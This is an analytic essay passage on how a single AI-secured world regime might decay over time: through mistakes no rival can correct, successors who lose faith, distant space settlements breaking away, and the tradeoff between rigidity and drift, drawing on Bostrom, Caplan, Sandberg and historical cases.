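If one government, or an alliance that shares control of its AI, survives the early coups and expulsions and has no enemy left that could overthrow it, it could still decay over the following generations. It might keep a ruinous policy for centuries, pass to leaders who no longer believe in it, or lose control of settlements too distant to govern. Some of these failures would end the regime, and others would only make life under it worse.

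### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Bostrom pointed out that a world of many states limits the damage when one of them goes wrong. Competitors may overtake or invade a state that stagnates. Its people may emigrate, technology from abroad may reach those who stay, and better-run countries may inspire them to reform or revolt. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

Soviet biology shows how research abroad can help correct a regime's errors, though slowly. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, suppressed its teaching with Stalin's support. Biologists abroad kept studying genetics, and by the 1950s Soviet scientists could point to advances their own country was missing. Lysenko lost control of his institute in 1965. If Stalin had governed the whole world, Soviet scientists would have had no foreign genetics research to cite.

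Suppose a well-run state has a 1 percent chance each year of adopting a ruinous system, and a badly run state has a 5 percent chance each year of getting rid of one. Over the long run, the state is badly run 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent, of the time. If losing outside pressure cuts the yearly chance of recovery to 0.5 percent, that share rises to 67 percent. The regime would then have to adopt ruinous systems only a tenth as often to bring the share back to 17 percent. Very capable AI advisers might make that possible, if the rulers listened to them.

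Kant preferred separate states for a related reason. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he judged that even a world of independent states liable to go to war was better than their merger under one power, because a universal monarchy would stifle the beginnings of anything good and then fall into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from a balance among vigorous competitors. In a 1786 essay he had claimed that China lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy to fear, but this is a poor example, since the Manchus had conquered China in the previous century. His argument that laws weaken with distance also assumes human officials, whereas copies of one AI system could apply the same law everywhere.

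Economic historians have made a similar case about growth. Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), and Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argued that Europe benefited because nobody rebuilt an empire on Rome's scale. A ruler who rejected an idea often lost it to a neighbor. Portugal's king turned Columbus down, and Columbus later found a backer in Castile. In Ming China, one government's decision was enough to end a program of huge ocean voyages in the 1430s.

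Critics doubt that political division explains so much. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China kept pace with England until the late eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead largely because of coal and American colonies. Eighteenth-century India had many competing states but did not industrialize. Competition between states can also lead to wars such as the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people.

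In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Ko, Koyama and Sng argued that a unified China could tax its people more lightly than Europe's states did, so its population grew faster in peacetime, but that it was more vulnerable to occasional disasters. A world regime might likewise do better in ordinary years but suffer worse catastrophes.

Growth may not require rival states, since companies compete within the United States. But rival states provide a check on a government that suppresses competition at home. A dominant power that had set up a hundred competing laboratories could still close them all, and their researchers would have nowhere else to go.

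Competition between states can also do harm that no government intended. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an *evolutionary future*, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two fought over territory. Similar pressure on digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might reward devotion to work and remove whatever did not help them compete. In an extreme case Assadi takes from Bostrom, they would lose consciousness.

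A world government could prevent an evolutionary future, which was one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton, so losing competition is partly a benefit. But Assadi names two other things that could prevent it. States could coordinate closely, or defense could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore what its neighbors did. Avoiding an evolutionary future therefore doesn't require accepting a single ruler. Someone who gives each of these three safeguards a 50 percent chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more.

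Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might make up for the loss of outside correction by deliberately keeping different societies within it. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy.

| Correction among many states | Substitute inside one regime | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors overtake a failing state | Regions try different policies | The center ignores the results |
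| People emigrate | People move freely between regions | The bad law applies everywhere |
| Foreign success inspires reform | Citizens can compare regions | The center censors the comparison |
| Other states intervene | The center replaces a regional government | Nobody can replace the center |

China has used the first substitute with great success. It opened a special economic zone in Shenzhen in 1980 and later extended many of the zone's policies nationwide. But Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, then a British colony, and Deng Xiaoping had visited Singapore in 1978. The experiment drew on foreign examples that a world regime would lack. All four substitutes also correct regional mistakes far better than mistakes made at the center.

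### Successors who stop believing

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived because of an inherent weakness or because the world was lucky. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), he noted that foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China changed from within after a leader died. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin's death. After Mao's death, Deng let people return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy.

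Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime's longevity depends mainly on succession, and that freer countries make succession harder. A regime that isolates its future leaders falls dangerously far behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn from abroad, they may stop believing in the system. *The Totalitarian Threat*, as *AGI and Lock-in* summarizes it, holds that Soviet party members lost faith because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier.

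A world regime would escape this dilemma because there would be no freer country to compare it with. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps to solve the problem of succession the main technological one. In a later Econlib post (2010), he wrote that Gorbachev's generation of leaders were no saints but "as tyrants go, they were wimps". He thought Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and kept power.

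The influence of free neighbors is less reliable than this account suggests. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and still runs North Korea much as his father did. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with their own government, apparently because the programs entertained them.

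A new leader does not always bring reform, either. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) accepts that more reform-minded leaders followed Stalin and Mao but disputes the usual explanation of how they won. The title of his book on the subject includes the words prestige, manipulation and coercion. If Nikita Khrushchev and Deng won through these more than through their policies, a different result could have produced a harsher regime. Succession would then bring change, but not in any particular direction.

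In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report two very different estimates of how much longer dictators would stay in power if they stopped aging. Caplan gave an ageless Stalin an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, had used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age changes the chance of losing power. He found that without aging, authoritarian leaders would rule for an average of only about four years longer than their current average of roughly 12. Few of them die of natural causes in office, because insiders usually remove them first, as in Svolik's data.

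If the risk of losing power were constant over time, an average of 16 years in power would imply a 6.25 percent risk each year. A typical ageless dictator would then have about a 1.5 percent chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to 2018. Caplan's estimate of an 80 percent chance implies a yearly risk of about 0.34 percent, roughly one-eighteenth as high.

Both can be right, because Sandberg estimated an average and Caplan was talking about one unusually secure ruler. Suppose that 98 of 100 dictators would gain nothing from living longer because rivals would remove them anyway, while the other two would each rule for another 200 years. The average gain would be four years. In Sandberg's model, the risk of removal falls as a ruler eliminates his competitors, which fits Svolik's description of established autocrats. Loyal AI could make every ruler of a dominant power that secure,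 and the historical average would then be a poor guide.

Sandberg estimated how long rulers stay in power, whereas Caplan's essay concerns whether their systems survive them. In 2016, eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, and *When Dictators Die*, published that year, predicted that their deaths would probably leave their autocratic systems in place. Regimes can thus change leaders every dozen years and remain much the same, although the Soviet and Chinese successions show that a few changes of leader matter enormously.

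Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55 because democratic institutions replace them regularly. Sandberg recommended a similar remedy for a world where people live very long lives, perhaps a limit of a century in any one job.

An ageless ruler's economy would not necessarily stagnate. *No Country for Old Men: Aging Dictators and Economic Growth* models a dictator who spreads a country's resources over his expected reign. In the model, growth falls as death or overthrow comes closer, and data on dictators from 116 countries support this prediction. A ruler who expected to rule forever would therefore have strong reason to invest. But a patient ruler could still make mistakes, and one who backed false theories like Lysenko's could go on backing them for a thousand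 years.

Technology could also keep a regime's values from changing when its leaders die and a new generation replaces them. Forethought describes a future in which people can design the preferences of their AI systems and perhaps of their children, and can alter their own minds so that they never doubt a religion or a political party. A ruler might not accept this, though, because if he made his own beliefs unshakable, he could no longer correct them.

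### Settlements too far away to govern

A government on Earth could keep close control of a base on the Moon, which a signal reaches in just over a second. A message to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, and one to the nearest star takes more than four years. If a settlement 50 light-years away rebelled, the news would take 50 years to reach Earth, and a fleet traveling at half the speed of light would take another 100 years to arrive. If the settlement's economy doubled every 30 years, it would be 32 times as large when the fleet arrived as when the rebellion began.

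Governors would have to act on their own judgment well before anyone rebelled. Officials in Spain's American colonies, months from Madrid by sea, could acknowledge a royal order but suspend it by declaring "I obey but do not comply".

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make catastrophic conflict more likely. Settlements would grow apart from Earth politically and eventually biologically, and the technology for steering asteroids away from a planet could also be used to aim them at one. Émile Torres had made a similar argument about expansion beyond the solar system in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018). In Torres's view, civilizations that had become different species, with different values and terrible weapons, could neither understand nor trust one another. No central authority could police them across such distances,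 so each would have reason to strike first, like Fearon's gunslingers without a sheriff, though centuries would pass between attacks.

*AGI and Lock-in* replies that settlements don't need a central authority if they all begin with the same stored goals and keep them. Two settlements that met after a long separation could resolve their differences by a procedure both had carried from the start. A regime that only wanted to outlive the Earth could also stay within a few neighboring star systems, which would keep communication delays to a few years. It would have to block unauthorized departures only until it had claimed every accessible region itself.

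However, another part of the essay shows that identical goals may not be enough. Copies of one human mind could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. A goal such as "protect this settlement" would have the same effect, since "this" refers to a different place in each copy. According to the essay, it would also be better for one central source to interpret complicated goals, because separate interpreters might come to hold slightly different values, but the speed of light makes this impossible over long distances.

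Expansion also makes it more likely that part of the regime will break away, though less likely that the whole regime will disappear. Suppose each settlement independently has a one-in-a-million chance each year of abandoning the founders' goals. A single settlement then has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping them for a thousand years, but the chance that a thousand settlements all keep them that long is only 37 percent. It is almost impossible that all thousand would abandon them.

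What happens next depends on whether attack or defense is easier. A missile fired across interplanetary distances takes months to arrive, so a ship or small habitat can move out of its way, although a planet can't. Forethought suggests star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever first held them could keep them indefinitely. Such strong defenses would prevent most of the wars Torres fears, but they would protect rebel settlements from the regime just as well as they protected loyal settlements from rebels. If attack is easier, the regime can punish rebels, but rebels can also destroy the capital.

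Sandberg has proposed backups as protection against bad luck. Under his proposal, reported by 80,000 Hours, when one civilization collapses, others resettle its part of space. A dominant regime could also rely on backups, but they would have been governing themselves for centuries.

### Too rigid or too adaptable

A regime can avoid drift by halting philosophy, technology and social change. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, even values that made no sense on reflection could survive if the regime prevented anyone from reflecting. Such a regime might last a very long time, but halting technology too early could leave it unable to leave Earth before the sun makes complex life impossible, in one to two billion years. It might fail much sooner if a new crop disease spread, or if a flaw appeared in AI systems that nobody was allowed to redesign.

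Tokugawa Japan is the usual example of successful stagnation. While the country was isolated, its rulers restricted firearms so tightly that, according to Jared Diamond, guns almost disappeared, though some historians think he exaggerates. This lasted until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which the government rearmed. A world regime would face no foreign threat, but if it discovered that it had given up something it needed, it couldn't buy it from another country.

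Allowing change has the opposite problem. Let *a* stand for how much change a regime permits. Suppose the yearly risk that change will transform it is *d* × *a*, and the yearly risk that it will fail to meet some new danger is *u*/*a*. The total risk is

*h* = *da* + *u*/*a*

and it is lowest when *a* equals the square root of *u*/*d*. With *d* and *u* both at 0.1 percent, the figures are:

| Amount of change allowed | Risk from drift | Risk from new dangers | Total yearly risk |
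|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The lowest risk of collapse this regime can achieve is 0.2 percent a year, which makes collapse more likely than not within 350 years. Suppose AI then made drift a hundred times less likely for any given amount of change. The regime could allow ten times as much change, but its total risk would fall only tenfold, to 0.02 percent a year. To do much better, it would also have to face fewer new dangers. The formula is only an illustration, but the same would be true of any regime that needs some change to survive and is put at risk by every change it makes.

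New dangers might become rarer. Forethought expects advanced AI to improve forecasting, and expects technology to stop disrupting society once people have invented everything important. A regime that reached that point could safely become much more rigid. But it would first have to get through a period of very rapid invention, when rigidity would be most dangerous and drift would be most likely.

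A middle course is to make only the procedures for change permanent, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and have AI enforce whatever results they produce. This would restore some of the correction that disappears along with rival states, because voters could abandon a ruinous policy without winning a revolution. But they would still have to recognize that the policy was ruinous, and they would have no other country to compare theirs with.

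Procedures can be too rigid as well. Amending the US Constitution requires the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the thirteen smallest, with less than 5 percent of the population, can block an amendment. Procedures can also be too weak to prevent their own abolition. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. That was well above the required two-thirds, although storm troopers surrounded the building and the police had arrested many opposition deputies. In response, the drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution barred amendments to its democratic principles.

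An AI that enforced such a constitution would have to decide whether a vote like that of 1933 was a real vote. It would need to know about intimidation and, in later centuries, about methods of persuasion that the founders had never heard of. It would therefore have to keep learning, which brings back some of the risk of drift. The risk is probably smaller than for an AI that enforces a complete set of values, because there is less to interpret.

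The hardest rule to set permanently may be who gets a vote. Fixed shares of the vote, like those MacAskill proposed for countries, would stop a government from designing new minds to give itself a majority. But founders who set those shares today would have to decide what share to give kinds of minds that do not yet exist.
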